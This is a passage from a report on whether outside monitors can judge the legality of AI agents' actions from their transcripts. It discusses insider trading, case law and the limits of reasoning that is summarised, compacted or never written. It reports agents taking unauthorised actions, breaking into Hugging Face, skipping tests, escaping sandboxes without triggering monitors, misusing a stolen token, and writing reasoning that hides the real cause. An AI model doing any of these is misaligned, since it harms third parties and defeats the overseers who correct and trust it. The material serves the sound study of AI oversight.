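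### Realists and interpretivists

These methods reflect a disagreement about what a mental state is. According to Lawfare, a session at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI distinguished realists from interpretivists. Realists try to establish the subject's actual mental state, as the subject experiences it. Interpretivists attribute whatever mental state gives the most coherent explanation of the subject's behaviour and best predicts what it will do next. Their view is associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people can usefully treat a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so predicts its behaviour.

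A realist wants to know whether the agent that deleted the emails actually aimed to obstruct the investigation. The transcript can provide evidence, but even a complete one might not settle the question, and a realist who doubts that AI systems experience anything may think the question has no answer. Interpretability could help if researchers could connect internal activity to mental states, but that connection is a large part of what is in dispute.

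An interpretivist would look at what the agent did before and after the deletion. If it deleted only the emails that the investigators had requested and left much larger files alone, obstruction explains its behaviour better than a shortage of space. A monitor can make that comparison from the transcript, but it may need more than one run, because two explanations can fit a single act equally well and differ only in what they predict for the next case. If the agent also deletes requested files when there is plenty of room, the innocent explanation becomes hard to maintain.

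The organisers polled participants, who split evenly between the two views when asked about humans. For AI systems, most favoured some form of interpretivism, though many remained sceptical about attributing mental states to AI at all. The workshop had a little over forty scholars, so the poll is weak evidence of how courts would decide. If courts did take the interpretivist view, a monitor could do much more with a transcript, because the agent's behaviour would determine its mental state as well as being evidence for it.

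### A merger email and a share purchase

For some laws, a monitor that blocks actions in advance could ignore the agent's mental state. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that an agent that never makes false or misleading statements to obtain property will comply with the law on deceptive business practices, whatever its mental state. Blocking such statements would do little harm, because honest businesses rarely need to make them. This doesn't work for insider trading, where the outward act is buying or selling shares. Blocking every share purchase would make a trading agent useless, so the monitor has to identify what separates the unlawful purchases from the rest.

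Suppose an agent handles an executive's correspondence and personal investments. At step 12 it reads a confidential email saying that her employer is about to buy a listed company. At step 400 it buys shares in that company for her own account.

The relevant American regulation is Rule 10b5-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its current text, in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, covers trading on the basis of important nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. The trader may owe that duty to the company whose shares they trade, to its shareholders or to the source of the information. Unless one of the rule's defences applies, a trade is "on the basis of" the information if the trader was aware of the information when making it.

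Finding the email therefore gives the monitor most of what it needs, because the email shows what the information was, when it arrived and that it was confidential. This assumes that compaction has not removed the email from the agent's context window by step 400. Investigators of human traders often have less evidence. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that a director's awareness is obvious if they attended the board meeting where the information came up, but that otherwise the only evidence may be circumstantial, such as telephone records.

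The monitor must still check whether the companies announced the merger between steps 12 and 400, since an announcement would mean the information was no longer secret. If the agent didn't see one, the monitor may have to look it up. The monitor must also establish a duty. The executive probably owes one to her employer, but the details may be in an employment contract that the agent never opened. If the employer had told the agent to buy the shares for the employer itself, there might be no breach, because the plan to merge was the employer's own information.

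It is also unclear whose awareness counts. If the executive read the email, her awareness is enough. If only the agent read it, current law has no clear answer, because the SEC wrote the rule in 2000 with human traders in mind. Under the rule's text in the eCFR, companies and other entities have a defence if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the entity had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. When an agent makes the decision, there may be no such individual. If the law treated an agent as knowing whatever somebody feeds into it, the monitor could at least determine what the agent knew.

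#### If the test is use

Under a different test, the trader must have used the information as well as known it. FindLaw's *The Return of Insider Trading* describes two 1998 appeals decisions, *SEC v. Adler* and *United States v. Smith*, that applied this test and rejected the SEC's view that knowing possession was enough. Jacobs and Dillon (2023) explain that the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in response to that trend, but they think courts may still take a different view, partly because judges are now less willing to defer to agencies. Nelson (2025) finds that appeals courts still disagree. Horwich (2024) argues that the meaning of "aware" in the rule is uncertain, that the rule exceeds the SEC's powers and that use is ultimately what matters.

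A use test would require the monitor to find out what caused the agent to buy the shares. In its reasoning at step 395, the agent may write only that the shares look cheap. That could be the whole explanation, or the email could have led the agent to examine this company rather than hundreds of others. The transcript contains both the email and the purchase, but it may not show whether one led to the other.

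An investigator with access to the model could rerun it from step 12 with and without the email, as Bürger and colleagues did with details of patients. If the model bought the shares in 90 of 100 runs with the email and 30 of 100 without it, the email would account for at least two-thirds of the purchases in the runs that included it. That might persuade a civil court, where a claimant usually must show that a claim is more likely true than not, although courts can be wary of purely statistical proof. It would fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A monitor that can only read the transcript cannot run this experiment.

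The burden of proof can make a use test easier to apply. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the court in *Adler* held that an insider who trades while holding inside information is presumed to have used it, and must then produce evidence that they did not. Nelson wants the Supreme Court to adopt such a presumption nationwide. A monitor could then flag the purchase once it found the email, and leave the executive to show that the agent had another reason.

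#### If there was an earlier plan

One good reason for a trade is a plan made before the trader learned the information. Quimbee's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Adler* describes how the seller, Harvey Pegram, relied on such a plan. Rule 10b5-1 now provides a defence for people who, before becoming aware of the information, made a binding contract to trade, instructed someone else to trade or adopted a written trading plan. The arrangement must either specify the amount, price and date, include a formula or computer program that determines them, or leave the person no further influence over the trades.

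Suppose the executive signed a written plan with her broker in March to buy 500 of these shares every month. The plan may be in the broker's files, and the agent may have been following a short standing instruction that does not mention it. A monitor with a perfect transcript would find the email and the purchase, and flag a trade that may be lawful. Anyone who claims such a plan as a defence has to prove it, so a sensible monitor would ask for the plan before reaching a final verdict.

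Once the monitor had the plan, it could use the transcript again. Under the text on eCFR, the purchase must follow the plan, and any change to the amount, price or timing ends the old plan and creates a new one. If the agent doubled the order to 1,000 shares at step 390, it did so after reading the email, so the defence would probably fail. The monitor would also have to check dates. Directors and officers of the company whose shares are being bought must wait at least 90 days, and sometimes up to 120, between adopting a plan and making the first trade. Other people must wait 30 days. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) added new conditions to the defence because of concerns about abuse.

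The executive might argue that the agent itself was the plan, since the rule allows for a computer program that determines the trades. Under SEC staff guidance reproduced by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025), people can hand over control of future trades if they are unaware of any inside information at the time. In the staff's example, a woman sets up a trust to sell 1,000 shares every quarter and keeps no other control over its assets. But under the rule, any other person who influences the trades must also be unaware of the information when they do so. An agent that has read the email would fail that condition if it counted as a person. If it counted as a program, the executive would have a better argument, though she would still have to show good faith. No transcript can settle whether the agent legally counts as a person or a program.

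### Which facts count, and from when

Courts have long had to decide how much context to consider when they judge people, and American law on police use of force is a useful comparison. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989, reproduced on FindLaw), Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, hurried into a shop for orange juice to counter an insulin reaction, saw a queue and hurried out. A police officer named Connor became suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. The driver explained that Graham was having a "sugar reaction", but other officers handcuffed Graham and threw him headfirst into a police car. He suffered several injuries, including a broken foot, before Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

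The Supreme Court held that judges must assess such force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. They must ask whether the force was objectively reasonable given the facts facing the officers, "without regard to their underlying intent or motivation". Evidence of ill will can still help a court decide whether to believe an officer's account of those facts. FLETC's *Part II*, training material for American federal officers, explains how the ban on hindsight can work for or against the police. The later news that Graham had done nothing wrong doesn't count against Connor, and learning the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record wouldn't have counted in Connor's favour.

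The Court noted in *Graham* that officers' motives are of central importance when the same force is used against a convicted prisoner, because a different constitutional provision then applies. If AI agents directed the use of force, a monitor could judge an arrest from what the agent knew and did, but to judge the same force in a prison it would also have to find out why the agent directed it.

The Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) decided how far back a court should look. Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and, about two seconds later, fired the first of two shots into it. Barnes died. The lower courts considered only whether Felix was in danger during those two seconds and found the shooting lawful.

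The justices unanimously rejected that approach. Courts must consider all the relevant circumstances, as the officer then knew them, and the inquiry "has no time limit". Earlier events can make ambiguous behaviour look threatening or harmless. The Supreme Court gave the example of a case in which police shot at a driver whose car had almost stopped. The shooting was justified partly because he had led them on a dangerous chase for more than five minutes and was still trying to get away. The justices did not decide whether Felix had acted reasonably, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

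These judgments concern the Fourth Amendment and do not govern AI agents in general, but they suggest that a monitor should read back to the earliest relevant fact in the transcript when the law depends on what the agent knew or could reasonably have done. A monitor that read only steps 390 to 400 of the merger example would see an agent buying shares that looked cheap, and would miss the email.

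When judging whether the agent acted reasonably, the monitor should also set aside what the agent learned afterwards. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's account at step 200 on what looks like a genuine request, and learns at step 250 that the request was forged. A monitor that reads the whole run will have read step 250 before it judges the deletion, so it should first reach a view on reasonableness from steps 1 to 200. But if the question is whether the customer actually consented, step 250 is the best evidence in the transcript. Later evidence can also be used for rules with no mental element. If the agent discovers at step 500 that a photograph it used at step 400 had no licence, that helps to show that the use was an infringement.

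Even a monitor that stops at the right step may have more time to think than the agent had. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three other justices in *Barnes*, reminded judges that officers make split-second decisions. He noted that when a driver flees, the officer can let the driver go, give chase, shoot at the tyres or try to stop the car by hand, and that each option is dangerous. A monitor judging an agent's choice would also need to know what else the agent could have done. The transcript records only the options the agent wrote about, which may not be all the options it had.

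The Supreme Court left open whether it matters that an officer helped create the danger, as Felix arguably did by stepping onto the car. Similarly, an agent might accidentally lock a hospital out of its records, then bypass a security control to restore access before a patient is harmed. Bypassing the control may look reasonable if the law considers only the emergency. But if the law also counts the agent's part in causing the emergency, the monitor needs to find the original mistake, which may be hundreds of steps earlier.

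## What the transcript does not contain

A mistake made hundreds of steps earlier can affect a monitor's verdict only if it was logged. The case for outside monitoring assumes that the transcript holds everything the agent read and wrote, and that this text and the model's weights together determine the agent's internal state. Both assumptions are reasonable for a standard model working alone on a single job. They are less reliable for commercial agents, which carry notes from one session to the next, delegate work to other agents and often return only part of their reasoning. The newest models can also do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down.

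### Reasoning that the provider withholds

Most companies that deploy agents rent the model from a provider, which decides how much of the chain of thought to share. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all given customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text, so a provider and its customer may hold different records of the same run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released in September, confirms that the company's own monitors read the chain of thought. A bank that rents the model and receives only summaries can't build an equivalent monitor.

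Specialist testers face the same limit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could see Astra's reasoning for two days of a three-day evaluation, according to OpenAI. It could not see the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when measuring how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested.

Government investigators may have to work from summaries too. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a diagram from the institute's technical paper in which one agent's reasoning is labelled "summarised". The label does not show whether AISI's staff also had the raw text. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how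 far it believed it was in a fictional test, which would matter to a court. The raw reasoning might not resolve this either, but a summary is less likely to, because it may omit a passing doubt such as "this could be a real person", which could be the best evidence of recklessness.

Investigators of another incident had the agents' chain-of-thought transcripts. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an inquiry. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that a lack of these transcripts would have greatly hindered the work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on what investigators need to know, describes a simpler case in which an agent cheated in an evaluation by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass. The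 plan to skip them was explicit in its chain of thought.

How much a monitor loses without the agent's reasoning depends on what it is looking for. OpenAI finds that monitors with access to the reasoning do substantially better overall than monitors that see only actions, though for highly destructive acts, the actions are usually incriminating enough. The reasoning matters most when an innocent mistake looks the same as a deliberate one, as when a model may be doing badly on a test on purpose. It matters for the same reason under legal rules that depend on purpose, such as the one against deleting emails to obstruct an investigation.

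Monitoring only an agent's actions also gives less protection than it used to. 凤凰网科技 describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

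Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want providers to give qualified outsiders access to raw, unsummarised reasoning, along with details of the model's basic architecture that the outsiders can check. These outsiders include governments, accredited researchers, evaluators embedded in the companies and independent verification organisations. Davies and Bearman accept that providers have legitimate reasons not to publish the reasoning. Competitors could train models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer.

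There are precedents for limited access. In a pilot risk assessment, AI developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may grant access to raw reasoning where this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. Anthropic has suggested it would generally try to share information about architecture with outside evaluators if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks. Davies and Bearman audited what Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October 2026 about outside access, whether people can read the reasoning, whether it is faithful, how often monitors miss harmful behaviour, and how much the reasoning helps monitors. No company had reported on all five, though each was reported by at least one.

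Ordinary customers are not on that list of outsiders, so a company running its own legal monitor could still be working from summaries even if every provider adopted the proposal. The provider could instead run the legal monitor on the raw reasoning and send the customer only the verdict. OpenAI already checks for misaligned behaviour in all of Astra's external traffic that involves tools, so part of the necessary system exists. But the provider would not have the customer's contracts, licences or purchasing records, and many legal judgments depend on those facts as well as on the agent's reasons.

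### Memory, other agents and the outside world

An agent that remembers earlier sessions may begin a job with a note such as "the company has full rights to the photo library". The transcript will contain the note if the agent retrieved it as text, but it may not contain the conversation the note came from. In that case, a monitor can't tell who made the statement, when, or whether "full rights" was the agent's paraphrase of something vaguer.

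Some offences are visible only across several sessions. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split up a larger sum to avoid the report. If an agent arranges one $9,000 deposit in each of five sessions, each transcript looks innocent on its own. OpenAI faces a similar difficulty with users whose harmful intent only becomes clear from context, and has a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. A legal monitor would need a similar safeguard, with rules on how long to keep records and whose sessions to combine.

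Text notes are at least readable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. According to the report, current AI systems store memories and communicate with each other in text, but future ones might store memories as vectors (lists of numbers) or keep changing their weights between sessions. Either change would weaken the argument that a copy of the agent can rebuild its state, because the copy would also need the stored vectors or the exact weights from the moment of the decision.

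Delegation can also split the record between transcripts. A lead agent making a brochure might ask a second agent to find a photograph. The lead agent's transcript contains the request and the file that came back, but a warning on the photograph's website appears only in the second agent's transcript. A monitor reading only the lead agent's transcript would find no sign of a problem. If it read both, it could see that the system as a whole had the warning, but it would still have to decide whether the agent that published the photograph knew about it.

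Agents can also exchange information that nobody arranged for them to share. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. A later agent's transcript would contain such a message, but perhaps no reliable sign of who wrote it. OpenAI has started to measure unintended contact between agents. Its staff have noticed agents communicating when they work for the same user in the same software, but its published tests do not cover that case. Even a complete record may be hard to read. Davies and Bearman point to an OpenAI report on misaligned agents that printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the sub-agents' original reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to follow.

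Transcripts can also lose information from pictures and sound. If the logging software stores only a file name or a caption, the monitor won't see a faint "editorial use only" watermark that was visible to the agent. Similarly, a model that processes speech directly can pick up the tone in which a customer said "fine, do what you like", but a written version of the call omits it. That tone matters when judging whether the customer consented. The remedy is to keep the original files and use a monitor that can process them.

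The state of the outside world is harder to store. A tool result records what a website contained when the agent looked, but not what the agent would have found on a page it never opened. That can matter when the agent is accused of failing to make a sensible check. A transcript may also leave out the state of a system before the agent changed it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made changes that left the machine unusable. A list of the agent's commands might not show which of them did the damage, because that could depend on how the machine was already set up.

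OpenAI ran into this problem when it tried to predict how Astra would behave on its employees' coding tasks. It took old conversations, replaced the last turn with a new one from Astra, and had another AI system simulate the tool responses using a partly rebuilt workspace. It could do this only for tasks whose conversation and workspace were recoverable. When a judging model had to pick the real run from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The imitation was good, but it reproduced only the kind of thing the tools might return, and a legal judgment may depend on exactly what they did return.

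Permissions are perhaps the most important outside fact for a legal monitor. In one simulated task, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI's monitor rated this as serious, partly because the conversation contained no explicit permission. The lack of explicit permission is a sensible reason to flag the action but a weak basis for finding unauthorised access, since the employee might have had a standing right to use the token. In another set of tests, some of the monitor's apparent misses came from approvals that a user had given in a later message, which the monitor did not have access to.

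### Compaction cuts both ways

Suppose the agent in the merger example compacted its work at step 250, and the summary left out the confidential email from step 12. A monitor that reads only the agent's current window will find nothing wrong with the share purchase at step 400, while one that reads the whole log will flag it, even though the agent no longer had the email.

Whether the loss helps the agent depends on how the law attributes knowledge. Under one method that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, a model counts as knowing anything that somebody gave it during use, so compaction would make no difference. If a court asked instead what the agent could draw on at step 400, the missing email might be a good defence. But a principal could easily manufacture that defence by having the agent compact its work shortly before every trade. Courts would presumably want to know whether the agent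 could still open the email, because an agent with a search tool and access to the inbox could retrieve the information, unlike a person who has forgotten it.

The case is harder if the summary drops the email but keeps a conclusion drawn from it, such as "this company looks like a strong buy". At step 400, the agent can no longer see any information about a merger, but the email is still the reason for the purchase. The agent might pass a test based on awareness of the information and fail one based on its use. A monitor could discover this only by comparing the summary with the steps it replaced.

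The logging software therefore needs to keep the original steps, each summary, and a record of exactly what was in the context window each time the agent acted. A monitor can then determine what happened and what information the agent still had. It may judge the agent too harshly if it has only the original steps, or too leniently if it has only the summaries.

### Why hard problems leave a written trail

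Even a perfect log contains only what the model wrote. The main reason to expect a model to write down its important reasoning is that it may have to. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the result of the one below, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it produces a token. To take more steps, it must write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass. On a long enough problem, the text becomes the model's working memory, which a monitor can read.

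*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives this necessity argument as one reason for optimism. The other is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested the necessity argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They made harmful tasks hard enough that models needed to reason in text, and found that the models then had trouble hiding what they were doing without considerable help.

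Results on Astra are consistent with this. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary text on another subject, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many such tasks there are.

The argument that a model must write out its reasoning applies to long chains in which each step depends on the last, but many everyday legal inferences are short. "This licence excludes advertising, and the brochure is an advertisement" takes two steps. Working out a merger from calendar entries, flight bookings and a bank's invoice may take four or five. A model could plausibly make either inference in a single pass, without writing out the steps, and might have been able to long before 2026.

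The argument does not cover knowledge from training. An agent may have learned in training that a certain photo agency charges separately for advertising use. It does not have to derive this, so the fact may affect its choice of photograph without appearing in the transcript. A monitor can look up the agency's terms and reach the right legal answer, but this does not show whether the agent knew them. Someone could test that by asking a fresh copy of the model. A correct answer would show that the weights contain the fact, but not that the fact affected the agent's choice.

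### How much a model can work out unwritten

AISI's figures of 40 minutes for Astra and six minutes for earlier models are estimates of how long a strong competition student would need to solve the problems, not the time the models took. The technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

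A separate test produced a similar figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses an existing set of tasks called Think Fast to estimate the length of task, in human working time, at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra could do nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

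The kinds of task on which Astra improved are more worrying for legal monitoring than the headline figure. It did much better on tasks that need several steps in order, including following a chain of look-ups, reasoning about causes, and the Sally-Anne test, which requires keeping track of a story character's false belief. Connecting a definition in clause 2 of a contract to an exception in clause 14 is a chain of look-ups, and working out that a customer still thinks an offer is open is close to a Sally-Anne problem. However, neither test used legal documents, and the 40 minutes a mathematics student spends on a problem can't be converted into minutes of legal work.

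Astra writes less reasoning than its predecessor, and its chain of thought is more often empty or nearly empty. This happens even though customers cannot turn its reasoning off completely, and OpenAI has no plans to let them. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in Astra's monitorability to these shorter and empty chains of thought. When it compared longer chains of thought of the same length from the two models, the gap in monitorability largely closed on three tests, including one on sabotage and one on impossible coding tasks, but remained on two others.

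In the same tests, Astra's actions gave a monitor more evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, partly because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily in one test. With the full transcript, monitors still generally did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, so the clearer actions did not make up for the missing reasoning.

In OpenAI's search for the causes, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If so, this ability will probably keep growing as models improve, even if no developer wants it to. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reporting on OpenAI's research into models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, also attributes the loss of transparency to architecture, training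 methods and efforts to save computing power.

Deployers still have some choice. According to Инк, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same result. A company could reasonably accept the extra computation for an agent that handles client money but not for one that formats slides.

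Developers may also be able to train models to write more of what matters. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the chain of thought as something a model learns because it helps produce the output, so its contents depend on training pressures. The researchers trained models directly for monitorability. This restored much of the lost monitorability in models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. In ordinary models, it made safety-related behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks and increased the amount of reasoning that affected the answer. The result is promising, but it would have to hold in the much larger training runs that produce models like Astra.

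### Whether anything passes between tokens unwritten

The second premise still holds for a model that does more computation within each token, as long as its state depends only on the text and the weights. In September 2026, press reports suggested that Astra might be different. Davies and Bearman describe reports of a "looped transformer", which lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, and note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote of wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW (2026). TVN24's *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować*, a Polish news report that draws on Axios, says OpenAI denies that Astra reasons in a layer hidden from overseers. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and describes this as unintended.

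The system card leaves open what Astra's architecture is and whether anything passes from one token to the next outside the text and the usual cache. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but that statement covers only one property of the model.

The distinction matters because "looped" could describe designs with different consequences. In the simplest version, the model sends each token through the same layers several times before moving on. This lets it take more silent steps, which weakens the necessity argument, but its state is still a function of the text and the weights, so a copy of the model could rebuild it. In another version, the model passes a vector from each token to the next, and the transcript would not contain that vector. A copy could still recompute it if nothing random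 had gone into it, but a monitor with different weights would have no access to it. An outsider can't tell which version a provider is using without the kind of verified information on architecture that Redwood Research wants, as do Davies and Bearman.

One published model does pass unwritten vectors between steps. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, examined a Google DeepMind model that drafts a whole block of text at once and then revises it repeatedly. At each revision, the model receives its current draft and a set of vectors, one for each position in the block. The vectors come from

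S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W

where ℓ holds the model's scores for every possible token at each position, τ is a setting that controls how sharply it favours the leading candidates, and W is the table of vectors that represent the tokens. In effect, each vector is a blend of the candidate words, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. The model can therefore keep several options open for a word, or change its mind about it, and no sign of this will appear in the finished text.

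The researchers measured how much this could hide using "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the longest chain of dependent calculations that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret. The upper bound was 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma model with the same underlying design. For DiffusionGemma it was 608,016, or 28.6 times as much, if nobody can interpret the drafts and vectors. The DiffusionGemma figure assumes 48 rounds of revision, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16, so the usual figure may be about a third as large.

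The vectors were fairly easy to interpret. Engels and colleagues reduced each one to its eight most likely tokens, or to the tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the likelier tokens were guesses at nearby words in the final text. If the drafts and the trimmed vectors count as readable, the opaque serial depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. Monitors also did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. The researchers warn that these results depend on particular design choices, and that later models could be much more opaque.

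A normal transcript of DiffusionGemma would still be incomplete. The model draws candidate words at random as it revises, so a copy of the model could not recover the earlier drafts from the finished text alone. This gap does not extend past the block, because only the finished words carry over and the vectors for the next block start from zero. The second premise therefore fails in the middle of a block and holds again at the end. A developer who wanted a complete record could store the drafts. According to Taylor, the AISI experts disagreed about whether architectures with hidden reasoning will become dominant, so it is not clear how common this problem will become.

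### Redoing an inference the agent never wrote down

Suppose an agent concludes, without writing it down, that the company's subscription doesn't cover advertising, and uses a photograph in an ad anyway. If the monitor has to judge whether the use was lawful, it can work that out from the subscription terms, and it doesn't matter how many written steps it needs as long as it reaches the right answer.

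The monitor's own inference is much weaker evidence when the question is whether the agent knew. It shows only that somebody with the same text could have reached the conclusion, which may be enough for a negligence standard or for the objective test that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. To show actual knowledge, the monitor needs evidence that this agent made the inference in this run.

An investigator could recover some of what the transcript leaves out by giving a copy of the agent the transcript up to the moment of the choice and asking whether the subscription covers advertising. If the copy correctly answers "no" without writing out any reasoning, the agent could easily have reached the same conclusion at that point. But the question may have prompted the inference. A person who has seen the calendar entries, the flight bookings and the invoice might say "yes, they must be merging" when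 asked, without having thought of it before. A wrong answer would be more informative, because an agent is unlikely to have known something that its copy cannot work out even when prompted.

Researchers could also look for the conclusion directly in the model's internal activity. Taylor reports that developers are starting to use simple versions of these methods in some products, while the more advanced ones are still experimental and not ready for broad use where safety depends on them. A probe might detect that the agent's internal state represents "this licence excludes advertising", but someone would first have to build and test it for that kind of fact. This is practical for a few common violations and much less so for the whole of the law.

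### Whether a model has privileged access to its own states

People usually assume they know their own thoughts in a way nobody else can. If the same were true of AI models, an agent could report its unwritten reasons more accurately than any monitor could infer them, which would be a good argument for leaving legal judgments to the agent.

In an early test, *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions about the first model. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even when the second model was generally more capable. This suggests the first model was drawing on something other than the record of its behaviour. The models were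 of the GPT-4 generation, and the advantage appeared on simple tasks but disappeared on more complex ones.

Later work has moved from predicting behaviour to explaining it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent and which parts of an input affected the output, and checked the descriptions against measurements of the model's internals. A model generally explained itself better than other models explained it, even when the other models were more capable. Davies and Bearman also cite an evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues, which found that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. Such an explanation can still omit the factor that decided a particular case.

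These findings support asking the agent for its account. OpenAI lists "confessions", in which a model reports on its own conduct, among the methods that might supplement or partly replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Taylor describes most training for this kind of oversight as at an early stage. For a legal monitor, a confession would be one more piece of evidence, and its weight would depend on whether the agent had anything to gain by slanting it.

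Any privileged access a model has to its own decisions must come from its weights and its current state. A copy with the same weights, given exactly the text that was in the context window, has both, at least in a standard transformer. Privileged access is therefore not a reason for the agent to make the legal judgment itself, since a monitor built from the same model and given the same text would have it too, even an hour later on another machine. But that monitor is also the most likely to share the agent's faults. A company that picks an older or unrelated model to avoid those faults loses whatever information the agent's own weights could have provided about the parts of the decision that aren't in the transcript.

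## Written reasoning that differs from the real reasoning

Suppose the agent making the brochure picks the editorial-only street scene and writes beforehand, "the licence covers this and the colours suit the brand". A monitor with the complete transcript can read that sentence, the licence terms and the tool call, but the sentence may not describe what led to the choice. The model may have picked the photograph because the user praised a similar one forty steps earlier, and written the remark about the licence because such remarks usually come before a choice of photograph. This differs from cases where a log has gaps or a model reasons without writing, because the monitor has evidence but that evidence may be misleading.

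### Faithfulness, legibility, coverage and monitorability

People often confuse four desirable properties of a chain of thought. It is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's decision. It is legible if a person can follow it. Its coverage is high if it contains the steps a reader would need to reach the same output. Its monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of the agent's behaviour from what the monitor sees, so monitorability depends on the monitor and the property as well as the text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" more broadly, for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence.

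Faithfulness is the hardest to measure, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore left it aside and had an AI judge score legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. The two scores can differ. A model that answers an English question by reasoning in Chinese scores badly on legibility but can get full marks for coverage, since a translator would find every step. Reasoning in clear English that skips the main derivation scores well on legibility but badly on coverage.

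All five models in the study, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage on hard questions. The models were from 2025 and had no incentive to hide anything, and the researchers counted only questions that the models answered correctly. Emmons and colleagues state explicitly that neither score measures faithfulness.

A monitor can reach the right legal answer even when the agent's written reasoning is unfaithful. In the brochure example, the agent's remark about the licence is false and may have had nothing to do with its choice. But the monitor can read "editorial use only" in the licence, see that the agent put the photograph in an advertisement, and correctly flag an infringement. Infringement doesn't depend on the infringer's state of mind, so the monitor doesn't need to know the agent's real reason.

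Reasoning that reads well can do more damage. Suppose the agent that deleted a folder of old emails after receiving a letter from investigators wrote that the disk was nearly full, that these were the oldest files in the account, and that company policy allowed it to remove anything over seven years old. Every statement is true. The text is legible, and its coverage is high because anyone could get from those premises to the deletion. But suppose the agent would have deleted some large video files instead if it hadn't received the letter. Then the letter changed what the agent deleted, and the reasoning leaves it out. A monitor that accepts the explanation will clear the agent of obstruction, probably wrongly.

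Faithful reasoning can also be of little use to a monitor. An agent might accurately state that it relied on an exception in clause 14, but that wouldn't help a monitor judge the result if the monitor didn't understand the exception.

### Planted hints and the tests that followed

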